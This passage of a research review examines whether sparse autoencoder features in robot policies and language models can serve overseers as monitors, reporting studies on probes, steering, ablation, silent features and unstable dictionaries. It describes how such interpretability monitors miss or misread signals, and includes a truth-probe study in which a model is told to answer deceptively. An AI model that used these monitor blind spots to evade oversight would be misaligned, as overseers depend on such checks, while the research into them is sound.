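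*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) made more progress on learning the dictionary. Its method also uses per-input coding throughout training, but then recalculates the strengths of the chosen directions without the sparsity penalty and discourages near-duplicate directions from being active together. In 16 simulated settings, with up to 12,288 concepts in a layer of 768 numbers, the method recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly, while standard sparse autoencoders got much worse as the number of concepts grew.

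Their results also help explain when a new encoder is enough. Per-input coding raised the correlation between recovered and true feature strengths from 0.83 to 0.98 when the SAE dictionary was nearly correct, but only from 0.16 to 0.17 when it was poor.

On activations from real vision and language models, Choi and colleagues' method produced dictionaries that varied less between training runs than those from six kinds of sparse autoencoder. This would save an overseer some of the work of rechecking feature names after retraining. But a consistent dictionary can still lack a feature for the property an overseer wants to monitor. The method also runs a search for each input, which takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder.

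A few very large activation components can hide a language-model dictionary's errors elsewhere, a flaw also suspected in dictionaries for robots. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but missed a third of the variation outside a single dominant direction. In strongly affected models such as GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's output had no match in a second training run. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards fixed most of these problems.

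This flaw probably doesn't explain why SAE probes lost in the two main comparisons. Both comparisons, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and the other by Smith and colleagues, used versions of Gemma-2-9B, where Delisle and Tan found the flaw to be mild, with about 92 percent of the top 50 features recurring between runs. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs were only slightly better for probing, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

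### Finding problems that nobody labelled

The case for using sparse features to inspect training data is stronger. When Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the top features seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation, and they might never have noticed this problem without the feature.

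Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature for full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with one. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature often didn't match the labels, and many of the mismatched sentences had been labelled grammatical but were not. A panel of three language models classified about 25 percent of the labels as wrong.

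Linear probes could find these problems too. The researchers ran their linear probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million pieces of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh, the two lead authors, write in a post about the work that the sparse features were considerably easier to use, because public tools already display what each one responds to. They also suspect that running a probe over general text would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important, since this shows only what the probe responds to most strongly overall. A list of features can show several cues separately.

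The automatic descriptions need checking, though. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A feature may also separate the classes well without affecting what the model does, so researchers ablate features as well as reading them.

For a robot, the same kind of inspection might reveal that a probe for "the target is the butter" had learned to detect a blue tablecloth. The overseer could then collect better examples and train an ordinary probe on them, without needing to run the dictionary during monitoring. The dictionary could even come from a different model, because the fault is in the data. Smith and colleagues did roughly this. They removed the misleading formatting before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. The probe outperformed the sparse autoencoder with a score of 0.999,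 partly because the autoencoder had helped improve the data.

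## Does the policy act through the features a dictionary finds?

A sparse feature can be useful for an alarm even if it has no effect on the robot, as long as it tends to be active when something goes wrong. An overseer who wants to read the feature as a decision or a goal also needs to know whether the policy acts on it. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the robot runs. They have found single features that strongly affect how an arm moves, but much less evidence of features that determine which goal the robot pursues.

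Their tests answer different questions:

| Test | What researchers do | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt version | Whether the dictionary keeps the information that the policy needs |
| Clamping | Hold one feature at a chosen strength, usually a high one | Whether the feature's direction can change behaviour |
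| Ablation | Remove one feature's contribution | Whether the policy depends on that contribution |

Clamping and ablating the same feature can give different answers. If two features carry the same information, clamping either one might move the arm, but ablating only one might change nothing because the other is still there.

### Running the robot on rebuilt activations

Jin and colleagues ran OpenVLA and π0.5 on the 40 LIBERO tasks while replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions at every step:

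| Policy and layer | Variation explained | Success, original activations | Success, rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language model, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

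At layer 16, a reconstruction that missed only 0.1 percent of the variation made OpenVLA fail every rollout. But π0.5 performed almost as well as usual with reconstructions that missed up to 4 percent.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two policies output movements. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens and picks one of 256 bins for each token. Suppose the bin for "move forward" has a score of 5.0 and the bin for "stay still" has 4.9. An error of 0.2 in the scores can reverse their order and stop the arm. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a small error would usually make the arm move slightly too far or too little, and the policy could correct this at a later step.

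Errors in the bins also compound, because OpenVLA generates the seven tokens one after another and each token affects the next. If errors changed 2 percent of the tokens independently, about 13 percent of actions would contain at least one wrong token, and each wrong movement would change the next camera image. In most failed rollouts, OpenVLA's movements shrank to almost nothing and stayed there. When the arm stands still, the policy keeps receiving the same image and so keeps producing the same output.

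In a closer comparison, Grant and colleagues found that replacing activations with rebuilt ones at any layer except the last reduced the original OpenVLA's success rate to zero. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in 80.1 percent of rollouts on average, compared with 95.4 percent without the replacement. The output format therefore probably explains much of OpenVLA's failure.

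OpenVLA's dictionaries lost useful information, even though they explained high percentages of the variation. On LIBERO-Spatial, a probe that predicted whether a rollout would succeed had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on the original activations but 0.79 on the sparse codes.

π0.5's success with rebuilt activations shows that its dictionaries keep enough information for these tasks. It doesn't show that the individual features match steps in the policy's computation. Any other set of directions that rebuilt the activations equally well would pass the same test, including the layer's original coordinates.

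### What averaging over positions removes

Grant and colleagues compared two ways of applying a dictionary to the part of each policy that produces movements. One encodes every position separately, and the other encodes the average of all positions and writes the same reconstruction back to each. The policies they tested included X-VLA, which has about one billion parameters and also outputs continuous movements.

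| Policy | Original activations | Separate reconstructions | Averaged reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

In π0.5's action expert, the positions represent successive steps of the coming movement. If one position has a value of +1 for "down" and a later one has −1 for "up", their average is 0. A dictionary could rebuild that 0 perfectly, but writing it to both positions would erase the plan to go down and then up. This is why π0.5 could fail almost every rollout even though the averaged reconstruction had an error of at most 5 percent.

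Averaging does less harm where the positions hold similar information. π0.5 still succeeded in 60 to 85 percent of LIBERO-Object rollouts with averaged reconstructions in the last four layers of its vision-language model, but never succeeded with them in the first 13 layers. Averaging also no longer made OpenVLA-OFT collapse when the researchers used the reconstruction to adjust the original activations instead of replacing them.

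Swann and colleagues trained their main dictionaries on averaged activations, including those from layer 5 of π0.5's vision-language model, where Grant and colleagues' averaged reconstructions failed. A dictionary like this may still contain useful directions for steering, because researchers can add a direction without replacing the rest of the activation. Jin and colleagues edit single features in a similar way:

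new activation = original activation + (α − 1) × feature strength × feature direction

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 leaves the feature unchanged, and setting it to 1.5 makes the feature 50 percent stronger. Anything the dictionary doesn't capture stays in place. The method can't switch on a feature that is off, because zero times any α is zero, but clamping the feature or adding its direction can.

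### Clamping movement features in OpenVLA

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features that MIND had matched to movements, such as "arm going up next", holding each feature for the whole rollout at 1.5 times its highest strength during training. They used a task absent from the dictionary's training data, with six to eight starting arrangements per suite, and measured the share of steps in which the arm's action was in the named direction.

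The 14 tests covered seven kinds of movement, some of them in several suites. In 12 tests, the share rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Where the movement was along an axis, the arm ended up 5 to 22 centimetres from its unclamped position within 20 steps. These are some of the results, including the two weak ones:

| Suite and movement | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Direction fitted to labels |
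|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Goal, +y | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Goal, up | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Spatial, down | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Object, down | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

In the 12 successful tests, neither clamping other live features by the same multiple nor using a random direction of the same length raised the share by more than 0.08. The effect therefore depends on the chosen direction, not just on the size of the disturbance.

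For the two weak downward movements, adding the directions of all features with that name raised the share to 1.00. But for movement along −x in LIBERO-Spatial, one feature reached 0.99 and the combination only 0.20. Features with the same name can evidently have different effects, so an overseer can't assume that a group will act like the member researchers tested.

The direction fitted to labels, essentially a linear probe's direction, steered the policy about as well as the best single features did, though the researchers also needed labels to choose those features. When no feature's name had passed the retest for a movement, Ahmed and colleagues clamped the feature that best matched the movement, as long as its precision was above one half.

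These results show that single directions in OpenVLA can control the arm's movement. They are weaker evidence about what normally controls it, because without intervention a feature never stays at 1.5 times its maximum for a whole rollout.

### Features that push the wrong way

With π0.5, the arm normally moved along +x in 36 percent of steps. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped a feature named for movement along +x, the share fell to 6 percent, compared with 48 percent when they clamped random features. The name correctly predicted the arm's direction without intervention, but strengthening the feature pushed the arm the other way.

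To investigate, the researchers calculated the gradient of the action, which is the direction in the activation that most increases movement along +x. For a small change, the effect of adding a feature is approximately

change in movement = size of the change × (gradient · feature direction)

If the product in brackets is negative, adding the feature reduces the movement. It was negative for all nine named features tested, which covered several kinds of movement. It was also negative for four linear probes trained on labels, so neither the sparse autoencoder nor the naming rule can be the whole cause. The cosines between these directions and the gradient were between −0.08 and −0.26, so the directions were nearly at right angles to the gradient but all pointed slightly against it.

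Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the inversion comes from the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. The mechanism might involve the way it refines each movement over ten steps. Suppose a feature records the current draft of the movement, and the policy uses this record to work out a correction:

new draft = draft + (target − recorded draft)

If the draft and the record are both 0.8 and the target is 1.0, the new draft is 0.8 + (1.0 − 0.8) = 1.0. Clamping the record at 1.5 changes the new draft to 0.8 + (1.0 − 1.5) = 0.3. The feature would predict the final movement well, since drafts and final movements usually agree, but raising it would reduce the movement. This is only a possible explanation, and testing it would require tracing how the action expert uses these features.

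The features that did push the arm along +x had unreliable names. Of the 20 features most closely aligned with the gradient, 14 were labeled "−x", with a precision of 0.04 to 0.37. Clamping one of them raised the share of movement along +x from 36 to 100 percent, compared with 22 percent for random features. It also reduced task success from 100 percent to zero. MIND's naming rule would reject all 14, so a monitor that keeps only features with reliable names may miss some of the features that influence the arm most.

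A policy causally uses a direction if changing that direction alters behaviour in the way its label predicts. Twelve of the 14 features in OpenVLA meet this standard at the strength tested, but the named features in π0.5 do not. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a feature's name in π0.5 still identifies the quantity through which the policy acts. Even if they are right, an active "+x" feature is only a sign that the arm will probably move along +x, and an overseer shouldn't read it as the intention that causes the movement. Suppressing the feature to stop the arm might make it move further.

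This problem may not affect the whole policy. The inversion appeared in the action expert, but Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5's choice of object along linear probes' directions in its vision-language model.

### Steering the phase of a task

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with features for longer stages of a task. They added one feature's direction to every position in layer 5 of the vision-language model, starting at the tenth step of the rollout. One feature is normally active while the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. In three tasks, adding its direction made the arm approach the right object, then hover above it without picking it up.

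They also used the feature that is normally active while the arm carries an object to its destination. In three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. When the task was to put a can of soup in a basket, the empty gripper ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

Both results fit the features' descriptions and look closer to goals than a movement along one axis does. But the same feature sent the arm to a plate in one task and a basket in another, so the rest of the policy must have determined the destination. The feature seems to represent a stage that many tasks share.

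Swann and colleagues also found many features with clear activation patterns that had little or unpredictable effect when steered. A feature's description can also fail to match its effect in language models. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse features steered language models much better when researchers chose the labels by a different method from the one used for Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions.

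Some features change how the robot performs a task without making it fail. Jin and colleagues strengthened single features in π0.5's action expert by 50 percent while the robot moved a bowl. Strengthening one feature made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual, and strengthening another, in a different task, made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher. The robot succeeded in all 50 rollouts. The first feature came from a random sample, so finding it didn't require the researchers' ranking method.

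Follow-up experiments with other features showed that the size of such effects is hard to predict. Strengthening one feature by 50 percent raised the bowl by 0.9 centimetres, but doubling its strength raised the bowl by only 0.6 centimetres. Another feature raised a milk carton, but no more than a randomly chosen feature did.

### Removing features tied to events

To see which features a policy depends on, Jin and colleagues removed them one at a time. They compared features that change around events such as grasps, features with high average strength throughout a task, and randomly chosen live features. The table gives average success rates, with ranges across four layers for π0.5:

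| Part of the policy | Nothing removed | Event features | Strong features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language model | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity predicted its importance better than the strength of that activity. Three event features accounted for nearly all of the 19-point drop. Removing event features also moved the arm 5.4 centimetres further from its normal path than removing random ones. Some of this change occurred in rollouts that still succeeded, so success rates alone understate how much the policy uses these features.

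Removing one feature from π0.5's vision-language model barely affected success. Several features may carry the same information, so this result doesn't show that the policy ignores the vision-language model. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features at once at layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8 to 8.0 percent. At layer 16, the same procedure changed success by less than one percentage point.

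The layers differ because π0.5's action expert takes in information from every layer of the vision-language model, and an edit can affect only the layers after it. An edit at layer 0 therefore changes almost everything the action expert receives, while an edit at layer 16 changes very little. If a late ablation has no effect, the action expert may already have received the information from earlier layers.

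In the action expert, removing almost any strong feature stopped the robot from completing its task. This shows that the policy depends on these features, but not that their labels are correct, since the robot would fail whether the removed feature was for grasping or for keeping the whole arm stable.

Jin and colleagues tested how task-specific the features were by selecting each one from an event in one task, then suppressing it in that task and another. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's action expert, where they reduced the features' strength by only 30 percent, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features probably support movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

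In the action expert, editing a sparse feature reduced success only slightly more than edits of the same size along other directions. Weakening a selected feature reduced success from 99.0 to 77.0 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for an edit along a principal component and 83.0 percent for one along a single coordinate of the activation. In OpenVLA, none of these smaller edits had a measurable effect.

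The damage also depends on how long the ablation lasts. On 12 tasks that π0.5 had completed without interference, removing one event feature for the whole rollout reduced the success rate to 16.7 percent. Removing it only for the 30 steps before the task would normally finish reduced the rate to 71.1 percent. A long ablation can push the robot into situations it would rarely meet otherwise, so some failures may come from those situations and not directly from the missing feature.

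Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect for 54 percent of the combinations of concept and task in π0.5 and 92 percent in OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that these policies spread a concept over several features. If so, an ablation can show that a policy depends on a feature, but an ablation with no effect is poor evidence that the policy doesn't use it.

### From movements to goals

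Most of these successful edits changed a direction of movement, a height or a stage of a task. To test whether a feature could produce a task's behaviour by itself, Jin and colleagues strengthened a feature that had raised a bowl during "put the bowl on the stove", but gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction. The bowl rose no higher than it did without the edit. The feature could adjust a movement the policy was already making, but showed no sign of being able to make the policy start one.

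Researchers tested features on a real robot arm, in a policy that had to approach either red or yellow chips. The more they suppressed the features at the action expert's last layer, the further the arm stayed from the requested chips. This could mean that the features help the policy follow the instruction, or that suppressing them disrupts movement in general. They couldn't reliably make the arm choose the other colour.

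The best evidence that a dictionary can capture a goal comes from an experiment in which Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler. They built a direction for the chosen task from the top 32 features of a dictionary for π0.5's vision-language model. When they added this direction at layer 5, the policy completed the task in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 74 for a direction computed from the full activations and 12 for the filler alone. The 32 features therefore kept most of a goal signal that the policy can act on.

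However, this signal required 32 features together, and the researchers obtained it from runs with the true instruction. They found no individual feature that an overseer could read as "the target is the butter". The result also depended on how they applied the dictionary. On X-VLA, the signal led to success in 54 of 90 rollouts when the dictionary encoded each position separately, but in only 2 of 90 when it encoded the average of the positions.

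Grant and colleagues also note that Swann and colleagues used sparse features to steer π0.5's choice of object on a real robot. Here too the policy had no competing instruction, because the prompt was empty. A harder test would remove a feature for the familiar object in scenes like those of Jiang and colleagues. If the arm then went to the requested object, that would be good evidence that the feature helps set the policy's goal.

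## Are the dictionary's directions the ones the network uses?

Clamping a feature can change how a robot moves. A stronger claim is that the dictionary recovers the variables the network computes with. If that were true, an overseer could read the active features as a description of what the policy represents, rather than only as useful signals.

Clamping a feature can produce the expected behavior even if the network doesn't use that feature's direction. Suppose a layer has two numbers, x and y, and the later layers use only x to decide whether the arm goes to the butter. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) doesn't match the x direction, but raising its strength by 1 raises x by 0.6, so clamping it could still send the arm to the butter. Most directions overlap a little with one the network uses, so a large enough change along them will have an effect.

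If the dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses, the feature for a variable should turn on whenever the network represents that variable, and removing the feature should remove the variable's influence. A second dictionary trained on the same layer should also contain the feature. Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on language models and small artificial networks.

### Itemising a truth probe

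Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe's score into contributions from sparse features, then asked which of those features affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". At layer 20, where the dictionary has 16,384 features, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

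One ranking orders the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights. The other orders them by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in a feature's strength would shift the model between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11 and 14 percent for lists of 16 to 200 features, so the rankings agree far more than chance would predict but still mostly differ.

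The researchers then removed groups of features. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27 percent of the answers. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and random ones about 1 percent. A comparison with exactly 16 features in each group gives a smaller contrast:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
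| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's weights made up more than twice as much of the activation as those high on both rankings, yet removing the first group flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the difference in flipped answers.

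Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature usually is, so the 12 percent overlap doesn't measure how much of the probe's information the model uses. The group in the top row does account for activity, because the researchers chose it by finding a small set of features whose actual contributions add up to roughly the probe's score. Removing that group flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1 percent. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features matter, and combining them with how strongly each feature is active gives a much better one.

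Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that the features high on both rankings account for most of the probe direction's effect on the answers. But removing these features changed the probe's score by only 5 percent, so most of their effect on the answers probably comes from parts of their directions that don't affect the probe's score.

These features may not represent truth, either. They might just make the word "True" more likely. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". The paper treats this consistency as a sign of causal control, but the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so more answers could change in that direction. Removing the features changed 12 percent of the "True" answers and 4 percent of the "False" ones.

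The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary. It also records only which of two answers the model gives, so a feature that makes "True" slightly less likely has no measured effect unless the answer flips. And the dictionary reconstructs the layer's activations imperfectly, so a variable in the part it misses could not appear among the features.

### Artificial networks with known variables

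In an artificial network, researchers can compare the dictionary with the true directions. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, built 64-dimensional activations that encoded 500 properties, 50 of which affected the output. They trained sparse autoencoders of eight widths and counted a true direction as recovered if some feature's cosine similarity with it reached a threshold of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. None of the directions for the 50 properties that affected the output was recovered in any of the 24 reported results, which apparently cover eight dictionaries at three thresholds each.

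A score of zero is lower than random directions would be expected to get, which suggests that something went wrong in the training or the scoring. In 64 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine above 0.3 with a given direction a little under 1 percent of the time, so a dictionary of 500 random directions would contain about four matches for each true direction. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

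Their experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B is more informative. They estimated each feature's effect on the output by multiplying its strength by its gradient. They set a threshold that the top 2 percent of features passed in a dictionary of 16,384 features, then applied it to wider dictionaries. A dictionary 64 times as wide had 15.6 times as many regularly active features, but only 4.35 times as many features passed the threshold.

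Wider dictionaries may mostly add features the network makes little use of. But feature splitting could produce the same pattern, because when a variable is divided among several features, each could fall below the threshold. The result also depends on the threshold. When Sarkar and Deka lowered it to a tenth, 21 times as many features passed.

In the original dictionary, 328 features had a measurable effect on the output. When the learned directions were replaced with random ones, 225 still did. A measurable effect on the output is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a feature's direction.

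### A feature at the right angle can stay off

Sparse autoencoders can recover known directions, at least in an easy case. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to store 32 properties in eight numbers. The network stored 22 of them and dropped the ten least important. A TopK dictionary with 128 features found a close match for every stored property, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. However, even a feature with the right direction may fail to turn on.

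Bal then presented each property by itself 500 times. For two of the 22 properties, the matching feature never turned on, although its cosine was above 0.999. The network had stored each of these two properties in the opposite direction from another property, along the same line.

For example, a robot policy might store "gripper opening" as (1, 0) and "gripper closing" as (−1, 0). A feature with direction (1, 0) lies along the same line as both. But its strength is max(0, x), where x is the first coordinate, so it turns on when the gripper opens and stays at zero when the gripper closes. An overseer who used it to detect closing would never get an alarm.

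A feature can pass a steering test and still be useless for monitoring. When Bal forced the two silent features to negative strengths, the output for the matching property changed 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average for one feature, and 203 times as much for the other. Removing the features had no effect because they were already off.

Checking the sign of the match would have revealed this problem without any intervention. Other causes, such as absorption, are harder to detect from the directions alone. Running the encoder on examples known to have the property directly tests whether the feature turns on.

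According to the paper's abstract, up to 77 percent of well-matched features were silent in a poorer dictionary. That figure counts the best match for each of the 22 properties, and most of those matches had a cosine below 0.90. In a repeat run, 18 matches passed the 0.90 threshold, and three of them were silent.

Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight sentences about it and eight others. Only seven concepts had a feature whose cosine with the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven features never turned on. A single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary might lack features for these concepts, but the estimates may also be poor because each used so few sentences.

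### Fifteen dictionaries for one variable

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, ran a larger test on AION-1, a network trained on galaxy images and data that survey software extracted from them. One of its inputs is a map of where the software detected an object. When Kendiukhov shifted the map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the network's estimate of a galaxy's brightness typically fell by 79 percent. AION-1 evidently has some internal signal for "there is an object here", and researchers can turn it on or off by moving the map.

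Kendiukhov trained 15 dictionaries on one layer, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and 16 to 64 of them active at a time. For each dictionary, Kendiukhov took the features that responded most to a correctly placed map, combined them into one direction, and added that direction to the activations produced by a shifted map. The score is the share of the lost brightness that this restored.

The main alternative was a difference of means, the average activation with the correct map minus the average with the shifted one. Another used principal components. All the added vectors had the same length:

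| Source of the direction | Lost brightness restored |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| Sparse dictionaries | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1–73.4% |

Every dictionary did better than the random direction, but only two of the 15 beat the difference of means. If a dictionary had isolated the variable the network uses, we might expect its direction to do at least as well as the difference of means, which also includes anything irrelevant that changed with the map.

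However, the signal in AION-1 isn't a single direction. The effect of shifting the map varied between galaxies, and it took 22 dimensions to describe 90 percent of the variation left after subtracting the average effect. A difference of means covers all of these dimensions on average, while a selection of features may leave some out. The result therefore shows that the selected features controlled only part of the signal, and the rest may have been elsewhere in the dictionary.

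Reconstruction error was not useful for choosing a dictionary. The dictionary with the lowest error missed 2.3 percent of the variation in the activations and restored 53.5 percent of the brightness. The most effective dictionary missed 6.7 percent, and only about a tenth of its features were live.

### Changes between training runs and contexts

Three of Kendiukhov's dictionaries, which differed only in the random numbers used in training, restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent of the brightness. The 18.4-point gap between the highest and lowest is larger than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference of means, so a test of a single dictionary could have supported either side.

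Ahmed and colleagues found that many feature names changed or disappeared between two dictionaries for OpenVLA. Retraining a dictionary doesn't change the network's variables, so at least some of the features must depend on the dictionary's training run.

The features active on a word can also change with context when the concept stays the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave language models short sentences about an object, such as "This is a shovel", and then added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically 20 to 60 percent of the features that had been active on the noun turned off. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, features that represented the properties of a shovel should have stayed on.

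Some of these losses may be legitimate. A feature for "noun directly after *a*" should turn off when an adjective comes between the article and the noun. The network may also have finished using some of the information. In the middle layers of the model that Bolik and colleagues studied most closely, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these were only slightly below the threshold for turning on, so a small change in the activation could have switched them off.

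Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption, showed much the same losses. Whatever the cause, an overseer who tested a "target is the butter" feature only on "pick up the butter" couldn't assume it would also turn on for "pick up the soft yellow butter".

### Curved concepts

One defence of sparse autoencoders is that these tests check for the wrong thing, because a network may store a continuously varying concept along a curve that no single direction can describe. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such curves in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, including a loop for the days of the week. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's output also changed gradually.

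Suppose a policy stores a robot's wrist angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. One dictionary might have four features that point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might have four at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Both can rebuild every point on the circle exactly. But the closest features in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so someone comparing them feature by feature would think the dictionaries had found different things.

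The example also shows why steering with one feature might work badly. At 90 degrees the activation is (0, 1). Adding the feature at 0 degrees with a strength of 1 gives (1, 1), which is 41 percent farther from the origin than any point on the circle, so the later layers would receive an activation unlike any they normally process. Moving along the circle to 45 degrees would instead give (0.71, 0.71), which has the same direction but stays on the circle.

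Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama and found that all five spread a curved concept over many features. When the concept was the calendar year, some features activated on every tenth year, and others marked the decade. Rebuilding a concept took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, so the dictionaries did not represent it compactly.

The features belonging to one concept were easier to identify by when they were active than by their directions. Features for neighbouring parts of a curve may rarely be active together, which itself helps show that they belong to the same concept. A statistical model of which features tend to be active together or exclude one another separated the features for colours, days and temperatures, while comparing the angles between their directions did not.

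If this explanation is right, dictionaries from different training runs should contain groups of features that cover the same curve and affect behaviour in the same way, even if no individual features match. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this to explain why dictionaries are unstable, but they don't test it by comparing training runs. Kendiukhov's results seem to count against it, because the 18-point gap was between combinations of features, not individual ones. However, Kendiukhov chose those features for their response to the map and added them as one fixed vector, which is not the same as moving along a curve.

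Testing groups of features also makes it easier to succeed by chance. A group with enough features in different directions can reconstruct all of the layer's activations, so it would contain the network's variable no matter what the dictionary had learned. A convincing test would use small groups and compare them with random groups of the same size. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping features after training as an unreliable workaround.

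### Features for operations

A feature may also represent something the network does rather than a fixed piece of information. Suppose a language model has a feature for copying an earlier word. Removing it should make "apple" less likely in one text and "car" less likely in another, so its effect on the output would point in different directions even though its role is the same.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for such features in Gemma-2-2B. They used four tasks in which the prompt determines what to do: copying a word, choosing a label, applying a made-up rule and translating. For each task they selected features that were active in at least 90 percent of the examples, whatever the words were. This gave 239 features across three dictionaries.

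The model depends on these features. Removing all the features selected for a task reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the dictionary. The largest drop was on the rule task, where removing 20 features reduced accuracy to 17.9 percent. Removing 20 other features that were about equally active left accuracy at 92.1 percent on average.

The researchers then removed each feature, one at a time, in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Only three of the 239 features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Among features for facts about cities and countries, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did. However, the effects of these features stayed within a few dimensions in 14 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the dictionary.

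Swann and colleagues' feature for carrying an object sent the arm to different places in different tasks. The feature may mean "go to the destination". If so, its effect should depend on the destination, and a test for one fixed movement would wrongly reject it.

This defence predicts that a feature's effect will depend on the context in a specific way. For example, removing a copying feature should make whichever word the model was about to copy less likely. Hoang and colleagues didn't report this test for individual features. They found scattered effects, which we would expect if a feature represents an operation, but also if it doesn't correspond to any variable in the network. The large drops in accuracy are better evidence, though they apply to whole sets of features.

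### Features with several dimensions

If the network's variables are curves, features with more than one dimension might capture them better. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests this on VLA policies. Its block-sparse featuriser gives each feature several directions that turn on and off together. A feature with three directions could represent the whole circle in the wrist example, and its three values would indicate where on the circle the activation lies. The researchers trained these features and ordinary sparse features on the same 52 million activations, encoding each position separately.

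They told a robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, but changed two or three features at the noun in the instruction so that the policy would choose a different object. They ran 60 trials with each method, using three pairs of objects and random positions:

| Outcome | Sparse features | Block features |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 88.3% | 100% |
| Grasped it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
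| Put it in the basket | 75.0% | 93.3% |

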